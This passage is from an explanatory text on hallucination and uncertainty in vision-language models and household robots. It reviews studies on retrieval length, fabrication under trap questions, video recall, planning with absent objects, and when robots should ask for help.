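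This measure comes closer to object-level uncertainty than token entropy or semantic entropy does, because it combines what the model wrote about one object on several occasions. It counts disagreements between captions about the object's identity, colour and material, but also differences that don't matter, such as whether a caption mentions a scratch.

If the score exceeds a threshold, the software requests up to two more views, choosing those in which the object is large and central. A language model then merges the captions into one description, following the later captions when they conflict with the first three. If only the first three disagree, it keeps the alternatives, for example by writing "white or gray". The stored description therefore keeps some uncertainty that a single caption would have lost.

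### Results on long outdoor routes

Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone tested the system on recordings from a robot travelling outdoor routes of up to 1.64 km and 35.8 minutes. GPT-5-mini used the finished memory to answer questions, some about what an object looked like and others about where or when the robot had seen it. The table compares different rules for allocating the same number of extra views.

| Rule for extra views | Question accuracy | Position error, all (m) | Position error, long sequences (m) |
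|---|---|---|---|
| No extra views | 0.711 | 41.8 | 53.5 |
| Random | 0.716 | 41.8 | 53.3 |
| Token likelihood | 0.714 | 41.6 | 53.3 |
| Entropy | 0.733 | 40.3 | 55.3 |
| View quality | 0.738 | 40.1 | 57.3 |
| Earlier log-determinant score | 0.743 | 39.7 | 55.9 |
| UQ-DAAAM | 0.761 | 37.8 | 58.9 |

Accuracy varied by about 0.01 between runs. The gain of 0.05 over using no extra views is well above that variation, but the lead of 0.018 over the earlier log-determinant score is less certain.

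UQ-DAAAM reduced position error from 22.1 to 15.5 m on short sequences and from 41.7 to 25.4 m on medium ones, but raised it from 53.5 to 58.9 m on long ones, an increase the overall average doesn't show. The researchers don't explain this. All four rules that clearly improved accuracy also increased position error on long sequences, so something specific to the new score is unlikely to be the only cause. Perhaps richer descriptions make more objects along a long route match the question, but the experiment didn't test that.

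Preserving uncertainty in the captions' wording seems to have helped little. Accuracy was 0.754 when the software kept only the best caption for each object, and merging the captions added only 0.007. Most of the benefit probably came from getting better views of the right objects.

### The 92.3% reduction in uncertainty

Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone also report that with UQ-DAAAM, 92.3% of the objects that started above the uncertainty threshold ended below it. The figure was 34.2% when views were chosen by quality and 5.6% when they were chosen at random. UQ-DAAAM has an advantage because the test uses its own uncertainty score, and it takes its extra views of the same objects that the test counts.

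Part of the reduction may also be mechanical. The paper proves that adding a caption with weight $\gamma$ changes the score by

$$u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}} = \ln(\gamma^2 + \lambda - \eta)$$

where $\eta$ measures how much of the new caption the existing ones already cover. It is never negative. If the weight is 1 and $\lambda$ is negligible, the change is $\ln(1-\eta)$, which is zero at most. Every additional caption then lowers the score or leaves it the same, even if it contradicts all the others.

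Suppose a third caption is added to the two with a similarity of 0.3, and it has the same similarity to each of them. The robot now has three conflicting descriptions, but the determinant falls from 0.91 to 0.784 and the score from −0.09 to −0.24. Larger weights counteract this effect. With $\alpha = 1$, the third caption lowers the score only if its average token probability is above about 0.93. However, the paper's appendix gives a different formula for the weights. Under that formula, no weight exceeds 1 in these experiments, so every added view lowers the score. The researchers rescale the scores using a calibration set, but they describe no correction for the number of views.

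The mechanical effect can't explain the whole result. Across the recordings, UQ-DAAAM requested about 8,300 extra views for a memory of 18,298 objects. If the random rule spread a similar number over all objects, it would have reached roughly a third of the uncertain ones. It brought only 5.6% below the threshold, so one arbitrary view was evidently not enough for most objects. Calculating the score from the same number of views before and after refinement would show how much of the 92.3% remains.

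The paper's "probabilistic guarantee" is that a higher-quality view is at least as likely to lower the score as a lower-quality one. This follows from an assumption that better views tend to produce captions that add less to the spread. The guarantee likewise doesn't ensure that the description becomes more accurate.

In one of the paper's examples, the first three captions described a bike rack as a box, a rubbish bin and a mailbox. The software requested a clearer view, and the model then called the object a phone booth with a sliding glass door. The rescaled disagreement score fell from 0.891 to 0.822, although the new caption was also wrong. Because the merging step prefers later captions, the final description mentioned only the phone booth and gave no sign of uncertainty. The score can be lower still when every view produces the same mistake. If the robot looks at the bowl from three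 angles and the model writes "white mug" each time, the captions agree almost perfectly, and nothing prompts the software to request another look.

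## Does more retrieved material mean more hallucination?

The household robot's software could fetch ten old photographs of the kitchen and put them in the model's context, rather than relying on a single note about the shelf. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection and adds the best matches to the input before the model answers. One photograph may show the mug clearly, but the other nine give the model more to misread.

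### How accuracy and false statements can rise together

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each photograph has an even chance of showing the mug, so at least one of $k$ photographs shows it with probability $1-0.5^k$. Suppose also that every photograph after the first has a 0.05 chance of misleading the model. The robot is right if the evidence is there and nothing misleads it:

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-0.5^k)\times 0.95^{\,k-1}$$

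If nothing misleads the model but no photograph shows the mug, we assume it outputs "can't tell". In all the other cases, it makes a false statement.

| Photographs | Right | "I can't tell" | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.63 | <0.01 | 0.37 |

Accuracy peaks at four photographs, but false statements increase from the second photograph onwards because the model sometimes guesses wrongly when it would otherwise have abstained. A study that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether more material causes more hallucination. The best number of photographs depends on the model. If each extra photograph misleads it with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, accuracy peaks at 0.94 with six photographs and is still 0.91 with ten.

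### Four things that grow together

Going from one photograph to ten makes the input longer, adds irrelevant items, creates chances for items to contradict each other, and can move the useful photograph further from the question. Each of these changes could cause errors and needs a different test.

| What grows | In the robot's context | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten photographs use ten times as many visual tokens | Add blank filler in front of the evidence |
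| Irrelevant items | Most of the photographs show other shelves | Replace the filler with irrelevant photographs of the same total size |
| Conflicts | A photograph from last month shows the mug on the left | Replace an irrelevant photograph with a contradictory one |
| Distance | The useful photograph comes first and the question last | Move the useful photograph and change nothing else |

An experiment can isolate the effect of length only if it keeps the questions, the evidence, and the distance between them the same, and adds only material without content. To measure hallucination, it must also count false answers separately from abstentions. Even accurate and relevant additions can affect hallucination, since true sentences in a prompt made hallucinated objects appear earlier in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions.

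Conflicts are the least tested of the four. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) points out that visual search often returns images that look very similar but don't fit the question. A search for the white mug would probably rank a photo of a similar mug in the office above one of the kitchen floor, so the extra items tend to be the most confusing. No published test seems to vary only the number of conflicting items.

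Researchers have studied the effect of distance for longer. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that text models had trouble using information from the middle of a long input. That result shaped much of the later work, but the models tested are now several generations old.

### Length without content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, come closest to isolating the effect of length, though only for text. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put the facts first and the question last, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. When the filler was essays, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%.

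Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces because the essays might distract the model. Llama still lost 48 points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of 50. The spaces separated the facts from the question, so they then moved the spaces in front of the facts. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B.

This last version is the best evidence that length alone does harm, at least in two small models. However, 30,000 spaces in a row don't resemble ordinary text, so part of the drop may be a reaction to strange input.

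In another test, the software hid the filler from the attention mechanism, so the models attended only to the facts and the question. Accuracy fell by 8 to 50 points at the greatest length. Only the positions of these tokens differed from the short version, so the result is better evidence about distance than about length, although Du and colleagues treat it as an effect of length too. Llama lost 50 points on programming with hidden filler, compared with 19.4 with visible spaces, so hiding the filler may itself reduce accuracy.

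Larger models did better. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school arithmetic and none on adding the three numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school arithmetic. The paper's figures for Claude are hard to trust because two different tasks have identical numbers in every column.

These measurements all count wrong answers, and an answer can be wrong without containing anything invented. In the paper's example, the model fails at an easy task without making up a number. It correctly works out that $x_2$ is 100, then writes a few lines later that it doesn't have the value of $x_2$ and can't solve the problem.

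### More images for the same questions

Wu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RAG*, varied the number of images while keeping the same 400 questions. Each question asks about a detail of a plant or animal, such as the colour of a flower's stamens. The collection has 200 to 300 photographs of each species, but on average only about one in twenty shows the answer. Wu and colleagues call these clue images.

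In one setup, the models received the best matches from a CLIP search. In the other, they received one clue image followed by photographs of the same species that didn't show the answer. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 100, and refusals scored zero.

| Model | No image | Clue image alone | Clue image and 19 others | Best match only | Best 20 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 37.7 | 45.6 | 28.1 | 47.6 |
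| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8 | 18.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4 | 32.2 | 35.4 | 18.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 26.2 | 38.6 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 36.6 |

All five models did better with 20 matches than with one. An obvious reason is that the top match was a clue image for only 26% of the questions, while the top 20 included at least one clue image for 73%. The term $1-0.5^k$ represents this benefit in the invented example.

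When the clue image was always present, the small open models did worse with 19 extra photographs than without them, which fits the idea that irrelevant items mislead them. The three closed models did better with the extra photographs. Wu and colleagues suggest that these models learn something from comparing photographs that show the feature with others that don't.

Fewer refusals could also explain part of the gain. GPT-4o answered that it couldn't decide in 15.8% of cases when it had only the clue image, which is enough to account for its low score there. Gemini did so in 7.4% of cases, too few to explain a score 24 points below its score without any image. Because a refusal and a false answer both score zero, the table can't show whether the extra photographs made hallucination more or less common. GPT-4o also scored barely higher with 20 retrieved photographs than with none.

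Two smaller tests kept the number of images fixed. With ten images in the context, every model improved as the number of clue images rose from one to five. The models did worse when the other photographs came from different species than when they came from the same species, so irrelevant items don't all have the same effect. For the robot, photographs of the same shelf on other days would probably be more useful than photographs of the garden.

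The position of the clue image mattered little for the closed models. Their scores stayed roughly level as the number of images grew, even when Wu and colleagues put the clue image at a random place among the others.

Adding text, by contrast, often led models to abstain instead of guess. For each question, Wu and colleagues gave the five open models they tested ten Wikipedia passages of about 150 tokens each. The search found the right species' article 97% of the time, but the articles rarely mentioned the detail in question. All five models scored lower than with no passages, and Pixtral-12B fell from 30.2 to 19.7. In many cases the models replied "I don't know."

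Having the right image in the context doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *VisRAG2.0* (2025) tested a small model before training it to use retrieved images. When the search had found the correct images, the model answered correctly on 24.3% of queries and incorrectly on 35.0%. When the search had failed, it mostly abstained. Relevant images seem to have made this model more likely to answer, even when it didn't read them properly.

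### Invented answers about long documents

The largest measurements of invented content cover only text. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, distinguishes whether a statement is true from whether the supplied source supports it. A model can add a fact from elsewhere that is true but unsupported by the source. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking about something that doesn't exist, because any specific answer must then be both false and unsupported.

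*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open text models on questions about synthetic documents. Software filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then turned it into documents using fixed templates. Some questions had an answer in the documents. Others were trap questions about entities that appeared in none of the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. Roig counts any specific answer to a trap question as a fabrication.

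The table gives the percentage of trap questions that led to fabrication for some of the models. Each figure is for the temperature at which that model fabricated least.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
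| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7 | 53.9 | not tested |

Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more with the longer input and seven fabricated less. Some of the seven were weak models that also lost much of their accuracy, so their lower fabrication rates don't show greater reliability. That explanation doesn't fit GLM 4.7, which lost only about three points of overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens while its fabrication rate fell by more than a third. But at 200,000 tokens, it fabricated far more than before.

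Roig concludes that fabrication rises steeply with length, and notes that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. This makes the increase look more general than it is, because only two of the seven models that were below 10% at 32,000 tokens were tested at 200,000. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose sharply, while Qwen3 Next's rose by only about three points. The large difference between them suggests that a model's training has more influence than the number of tokens.

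The study doesn't show that length itself caused the increase, because longer inputs also contained more documents. More documents bring more names that resemble the one in a trap question, and they move the relevant passage further away on average. Each length also had its own documents and questions, which can badly distort the comparison when there are few questions. In Roig's smaller earlier study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next appeared to improve from 40.9% fabrication at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000. Roig suspected that the 32,000-token test had too few questions, and the improvement disappeared in the larger study.

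The results show that finding facts and refusing to invent them are different abilities. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered about 90% and 91% of the questions that required finding a fact in a single document. On the trap questions, Llama fabricated an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. A test limited to facts in the documents would give them nearly equal scores. Similarly, two robots could be equally good at finding a mug in a set of photographs but differ in how often they invent an answer when the owner asks about a teapot that was never there.

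### More frames of a video

Software that passes a video to a model has to decide how many frames to include. *MESH* (2025), a test of hallucination in video models, includes questions about which characters appear. With more frames, LLaVA-Video and Aria became more accurate, while other models got worse. All the models did worse with frames taken from across the whole video than with frames around the relevant moment, which the study attributes to noise from irrelevant frames. For questions about actions, though, a single frame wasn't enough.

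In *Good Memory Has ECC*, Berman and Deng (2026) test how much of a video a model can recall. Their benchmark, ECCBench, includes artificial videos in which letters move down three conveyor belts. Each frame introduces one letter from a set of 16. The model watches the video and a short clip of three to six letters, then says whether the clip's letters appeared in the video in the same order and on the same belts. It can answer yes, no or unsure. About half of the clips come from the video, so guessing scores about 50%.

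Berman and Deng also tested whether models abstain more when wrong answers are penalized more heavily. Under a lenient rule, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1. Under a strict rule, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4. Saying "unsure" earned 0 under both. By the reasoning behind Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule, a model should answer under the lenient rule if it is more than 25% confident and under the strict rule only if it is more than 80% confident. The prompt stated these thresholds.

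The accuracy columns below are for videos with random letters, and "unsure" counts as wrong. The other two columns come from a separate run on videos of 8 and 16 frames.

| Model | Right at 16 frames (%) | Right at 64 frames (%) | Answered, +3/−1 (%) | Answered, +1/−4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 73.8 | 71.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9 | 64.4 | 99.9 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.4 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 |
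| Qwen3-Omni | 72.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 68.4 | 50.3 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74.1 | 48.4 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking | 86.9 | 50.9 | 94.7 | 95.9 |

The model that did best on the 16-frame videos fell to chance at 64 frames, while GLM-4.5V and two of the Qwen models lost only a few points. As with Roig's documents, length was not the only thing that changed. A longer video contains more letter sequences that almost match the clip, and the matching frames are further from the question on average. The results therefore show that recall gets worse on longer videos in some models, but they don't establish why.

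Perception can't explain the whole decline, because the frames look the same at every length and the two InternVL3.5 models could read most of the short videos. The evidence is less clear for stronger models. Berman and Deng gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro an easier task, in which a short pattern repeats with one or two deviations. The models got 92 to 93% right on a text version of 256 symbols, but only 51 to 53%, no better than guessing, on a video of 256 frames. These three models have no published score on very short videos of this kind, so they may have had trouble reading the letters and belts as well as remembering them.

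### When a recall failure becomes a false statement

A model that forgets part of a video can say that it is unsure instead of giving a false answer. If $R$ is the share of all questions that the model answers and $C$ is the share that it answers correctly, the share that it answers falsely is $R - C$. This share can stay the same when accuracy falls if the model also abstains more, but if the model answers every question, each percentage point of lost accuracy adds a percentage point of false answers.

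InternVL3.5-8B answered every question under both payoff rules. If it also did so in the recall test, about 26% of its answers were false at 16 frames and 52% at 64. We have to assume it did, because the payoff test didn't use 64-frame synthetic videos. But Berman and Deng report that models almost never abstained in the test with repeating patterns, where most were guessing at 256 frames.

Changing the scoring rule should have changed behaviour a great deal, since many answers that meet a 25% confidence threshold fall short of an 80% one. Under the 80% rule, Qwen3-Omni answered every question and got 68.0% right, for an average of $0.68 - 4 \times 0.32 = -0.60$ points per question, which is worse than if it had said "unsure" every time. The thinking version of InternVL3.5-8B answered slightly more often when errors were penalised more heavily.

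A high answer rate can be reasonable, as it was for GLM-4.5V on real videos of 64 frames, mostly of people working in kitchens. Under the strict rule, the model answered every question, got 90.3% right, and averaged about half a point. It could still have scored higher by withholding its most doubtful answers.

Some models do have information about which answers are doubtful. On the same kitchen videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced its answer rate from 67% to 61% under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, it had been 56 percentage points less accurate on the questions it dropped than on those it kept, so it chose well which questions to drop but dropped too few. On the conveyor belts it chose poorly, dropping roughly 30 questions that it had answered correctly more often than the rest.

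Berman and Deng also count a reply as an abstention if it runs out of space or lacks a properly formatted answer. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered fewer than 60% of the conveyor-belt questions under either rule, but some of its apparent abstentions may have been unfinished reasoning.

### Searching a video instead of watching all of it

If more frames can hurt, the software could select a few relevant ones. Berman and Deng tried this with a search system that cuts each video into overlapping windows of 16 frames. It gives Qwen3-Omni the window that best matches the question for 64-frame videos, and the best three for longer videos. The table compares this with giving the same model the whole video, on the same questions.

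| Kitchen and football videos | Retrieved windows (% right) | Whole video (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 frames | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| 128 frames | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| 512 frames | 73.9 | 71.9 |

At 512 frames, the model with retrieval received at most 48 frames, less than a tenth of the video, and its accuracy was about the same. The two-point lead amounts to only four questions out of 199. Removing most of the irrelevant frames didn't solve the problem of long videos, but it did no visible harm.

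On the conveyor-belt videos, accuracy was 58.4% with retrieval and 62.8% with the whole video. In a separate check, the search found the correct window only 33% of the time. A search of a kitchen video can look for a person opening a fridge, but the windows of a conveyor-belt video all look much alike.

Another experiment kept the video the same but limited which parts the model could attend to while writing its answer. Sixteen conveyor-belt frames normally give InternVL3.5-8B about 4,100 visual tokens. Keeping only the 1,024 positions that got the most attention from the end of the prompt raised accuracy slightly, from 61.7% to 64.7%. A different selection method lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 53.0%. The choice of tokens seems to matter at least as much as their number.

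Even with a small context, retrieval can mislead the model, because the search always returns its closest match, even if the event never happened. Qwen3-Omni rarely rejected such a match as irrelevant. On questions about events absent from the real videos, its accuracy with retrieval fell from 62.9% at 64 frames to 46.3% at 512. Berman and Deng don't give the same figure for the whole video, so it's unclear how much of this decline retrieval caused. But a longer video gives the search more scenes to choose from, so the best wrong match becomes more convincing.

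The size of the collection can therefore matter even when the amount of retrieved material stays small. After a year in the house, the robot's memory might hold thousands of photographs. If its owner asks whether anyone put the blue teapot on the shelf, and nobody did, the search will still return the three closest matches. A model that treats every retrieved photograph as evidence would tell the owner that the teapot is on the shelf. Leaving the question unanswered would be better, and HaluMem's longest histories mostly led memory systems to do that more often.

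## Agents that act on what they think they see

A robot's movements determine what its camera records next, whereas a model that answers questions about stored photographs has no control over what they show. A robot's false belief therefore affects later steps both by staying in the context as text and by steering the robot towards some views and away from others. But movement can also bring new evidence against the belief.

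Suppose the household robot mistakes a grey bowl at the left end of the shelf for the white mug and reaches for it. If the gripper meets a wide rim instead of a handle and the camera, now much closer, shows a grey object, the model corrects the mistake and searches the shelf again. But if the gripper hides most of the bowl, the model continues to identify it as a mug. When the robot turns towards the coffee machine, the real mug leaves the camera's view, and the model can then detect the error only from the bowl itself.

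*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) describes the same problem in navigation, where a robot that takes one wrong turn bases its next decisions on pictures of the wrong place. The repair probability $r$ thus depends on what the robot has just done. In an invented example, if the model has a 0.5 chance of recognising the bowl during the grasp but only 0.02 at each later step, a third of such errors will remain 20 steps later. This suggests that a robot should check what it is holding before it turns away from the shelf.

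### Plans that use absent objects

A robot can also go wrong before it moves, if its plan relies on something that isn't in the room. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave 12 language models household instructions and a list of the objects in the scene. The models had to turn each instruction into formal goals, such as having the book on the shelf, which other software would convert into movements. The researchers made the task and the scene conflict in four ways:

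- They mentioned an absent object in the instruction, for example by asking the robot to shelve books without bumping into a printer.
- They removed an object that the task required from the scene.
- They renamed the objects in the scene, so that a bucket became a pail.
- They replaced the scene with an unrelated one that contained nothing the task required.

The 2,574 prompts used two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The table gives the percentage of objects named in the models' VirtualHome goals that weren't in the scene.

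| Model | No conflict | Absent object mentioned | Required object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
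| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Larger models mostly ignored the printer, but many still made plans for an impossible task. One model was asked to put a book on a shelf in a scene with only a scanner, a table and a floor. It set the goal of having the book on the shelf, when it should have returned an empty plan. Models did better in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are closer to the goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash never used absent objects in BEHAVIOR's unrelated scenes, though GPT-4o's rate was still 31.9%.

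The figures for renamed objects measure mismatched names rather than false statements about the scene. If a model calls a pail a bucket, the next program may fail to find the object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest rate comes from this kind of mismatch.

With its thinking mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash used more absent objects in the test where something was missing from the scene, but fewer in the other two tests. This result comes from only one model, but it fits the concern Zhou and colleagues raised about long reasoning.

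A plan can also be wrong even when every object in it is present. One model, asked to turn on the washing machine in a bathroom without one, turned on the shower. Another correctly stated that there was no cat to stroke, then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. Neither counts as a hallucination in the table.

Chakraborty and colleagues then told three of the smaller models which objects in their goals were absent and asked for a revision. Llama-3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 25.6% to 2.3% when the instruction mentioned an absent object, but only from 38.5% to 17.2% in unrelated scenes. Gemma-2-9b's rate in unrelated scenes was still 38.2% after the feedback. A model may therefore keep planning around an absent object even after being told explicitly that it isn't there.

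The models received the scene as an accurate text list, so none of these errors came from misreading a picture. They resemble the errors in the dialogues where models explained why a nonexistent kettle was steaming. A robot with a camera would face the same problem and would also make errors of perception.

HEAL also includes a small test with images, in which three vision-language models received instructions that mentioned an absent object. The models included that object in their goals in 32 to 47% of cases with only a picture of the scene, 30 to 41% with only the list, and 24 to 36% with both. But a real robot's list would usually come from its own vision software, so the list and the picture could lead to the same mistake. HEAL didn't carry out the goals, so it can't show whether a robot would give up if it found a bare wall instead of a washing machine.

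### Errors that outlast a blurred picture

A robot's camera image may blur briefly as the robot turns. *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the errors a model makes at such moments persist once the picture is clear. The benchmark has more than 500 video sequences with motion blur, sensor noise, compression damage and similar faults. In the sequences that test recovery, the early frames are degraded and the later ones are clean, and the model answers questions about both in a single dialogue. In the paper's illustration, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in a degraded frame and keeps reporting the truck in the clear frames that follow.

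The hallucination rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. For the recovery rate, the researchers take the $E$ mistakes that a model made and count how many it had corrected by its final answer:

$$\mathcal R = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \mathbb 1\big(y_i^{\text{final}} = y_i^{\text{true}}\big)$$

The remaining share, $1-\mathcal R$, measures persistence. A third measure, temporal consistency, is the share of questions about the order of events for which the model's answer matches that order.

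| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Temporal consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 78.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2 | 75.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.1 | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 24.2 | 58.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.8 | 42.5 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA-7B | 27.5 | 41.2 | 32.5 |

GPT-4o, the best of the 16 models at recovering, left 21.5% of its errors uncorrected, and LLaVA-7B left 58.8%. All these models are several generations old. Within the Qwen, Llama and Molmo families, the larger model always recovered more often.

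These figures probably overstate the harm done by earlier errors, because a model can also misread a clear frame with no false statement in its context. Asking the last question again in a new session, with only the clear frame, would show whether the model makes the same mistake without the earlier errors. Lin, Wan and colleagues report that LLaVA-7B's hallucination rate was 16.9% on clean sequences and 27.5% on degraded ones, but this comparison doesn't separate errors made during the blur from errors made after it.

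The comparison between models is also uncertain. The benchmark software adjusts how it damages the videos based on each model's results, so different models may have been tested on different videos. It also takes its reference answers from Qwen-VL-7B, after filtering out the uncertain ones, so it may mark a stronger model's correct answer wrong.

### Why agents fail at long tasks

In DIQ-H, the model's answers don't affect the rest of the video. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose actions do affect what happens next. The agents browsed websites, typed operating-system commands, queried databases or planned movements for simulated robot arms, and the researchers made the tasks longer by adding subtasks. Of 3,132 runs by agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, 1,995 failed. A language model then attributed each failure to one of seven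 causes.

| Cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or puts them in the wrong order |
| Environment | The surroundings change, or an action fails, and the agent doesn't detect it |
| Instruction | The instruction is vague, or the agent misses part of it |
| False assumption | The agent relies on something it hasn't checked |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an early constraint, often one still in its context |
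| Memory limitation | Information no longer fits into the context or gets lost in a summary |
| History error accumulation | An early mistake stays uncorrected and later steps build on it |

Planning errors were the most common cause, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitations caused 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's, about 11% overall. Accumulated history errors caused 0.1% of failures in the operating-system tasks, which is about one run, and none in the other three areas.

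The 0.1% figure doesn't show that errors rarely compound, because Wang and colleagues' rule for labelling their example failures uses the nearest cause at the step where the run goes wrong. If the robot mistakes a bowl for a mug and plans its movements around it, the failure might count as a false assumption or a planning error, however many later steps build on the mistake. The researchers also say that planning errors often arise early and spread through later actions. The shares they report are therefore better evidence of where failures begin than of how they grow.

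The labels are also fairly uncertain. The language model's labels closely matched a human expert's on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement between two human experts was lower (0.61). One figure caption attributes the same results to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On the robot-arm tasks, the GPT-5-based agent's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. If a longer task were just two short ones with independent errors, the agent would succeed about 86% of the time. Combining tasks evidently creates new ways to fail. In one run, the robot tried to grasp a second cube while still holding the first.

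That agent received the objects' positions as text and wrote the whole plan before the arms moved, so it never saw the occupied gripper and could not discover its mistake. Its failures therefore don't measure how well it could see or how often feedback from its actions would have corrected it.

The two computer-use studies also don't give a rate of visual errors for agents that operate screens. The web agents worked from text versions of the pages, with a number for each button and link, while the desktop agents that Duan, Jia and colleagues recorded used screenshots.

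### Asking an agent how sure it is

If feedback from the world may come too late to correct an error, the agent can stop or ask for help before it acts. The simplest way to decide when is to have the model state its confidence. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, tried this with three agents on 30 tasks in the video game Minecraft. The agents separately stated their confidence in what they perceived and in the action they had planned.

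Calibration was measured by the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. When asked directly for its confidence, the GPT-4V agent had a gap of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69 for predicting failures. Asking it to reason step by step first reduced the gap to 0.16 and raised the AUROC to 0.83. The other two agents, which used smaller models trained for Minecraft, did worse. The best AUROC for one of them, MineLLM, was 0.64.

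With the plain question, confidence in perception predicted failure better than confidence in reasoning (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.71). That is encouraging for errors like the misplaced mug, but the models are old, and stated confidence worked badly for the newer ones Seifi and colleagues tested.

The main scores were also averages over all the steps of a task, which can hide the one step that matters. If the robot states a confidence of 0.95 at 19 steps and 0.2 when it identifies the mug, the average is still 0.91. Stated confidence does not guarantee that a single step or a whole task will succeed.

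### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction uses a model's unreliable probabilities to produce a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the operator chooses. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should ask a person. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

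A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each of the five. To set the threshold, the researchers use $N$ earlier situations for which they know the right option. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the acceptable error rate is $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. In a new situation $x$, the software keeps the set

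$$C(x) = \{\,y : P(y \mid x) \geq 1-\hat q\,\}$$

The robot acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks.

Suppose nine earlier situations gave scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.85. For a success rate of 80%, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.65, so the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives "reach right" 0.6 and "reach left" 0.3, the robot reaches right without asking. For a success rate of 90%, the threshold is 0.85, so both options remain and the robot asks its owner.

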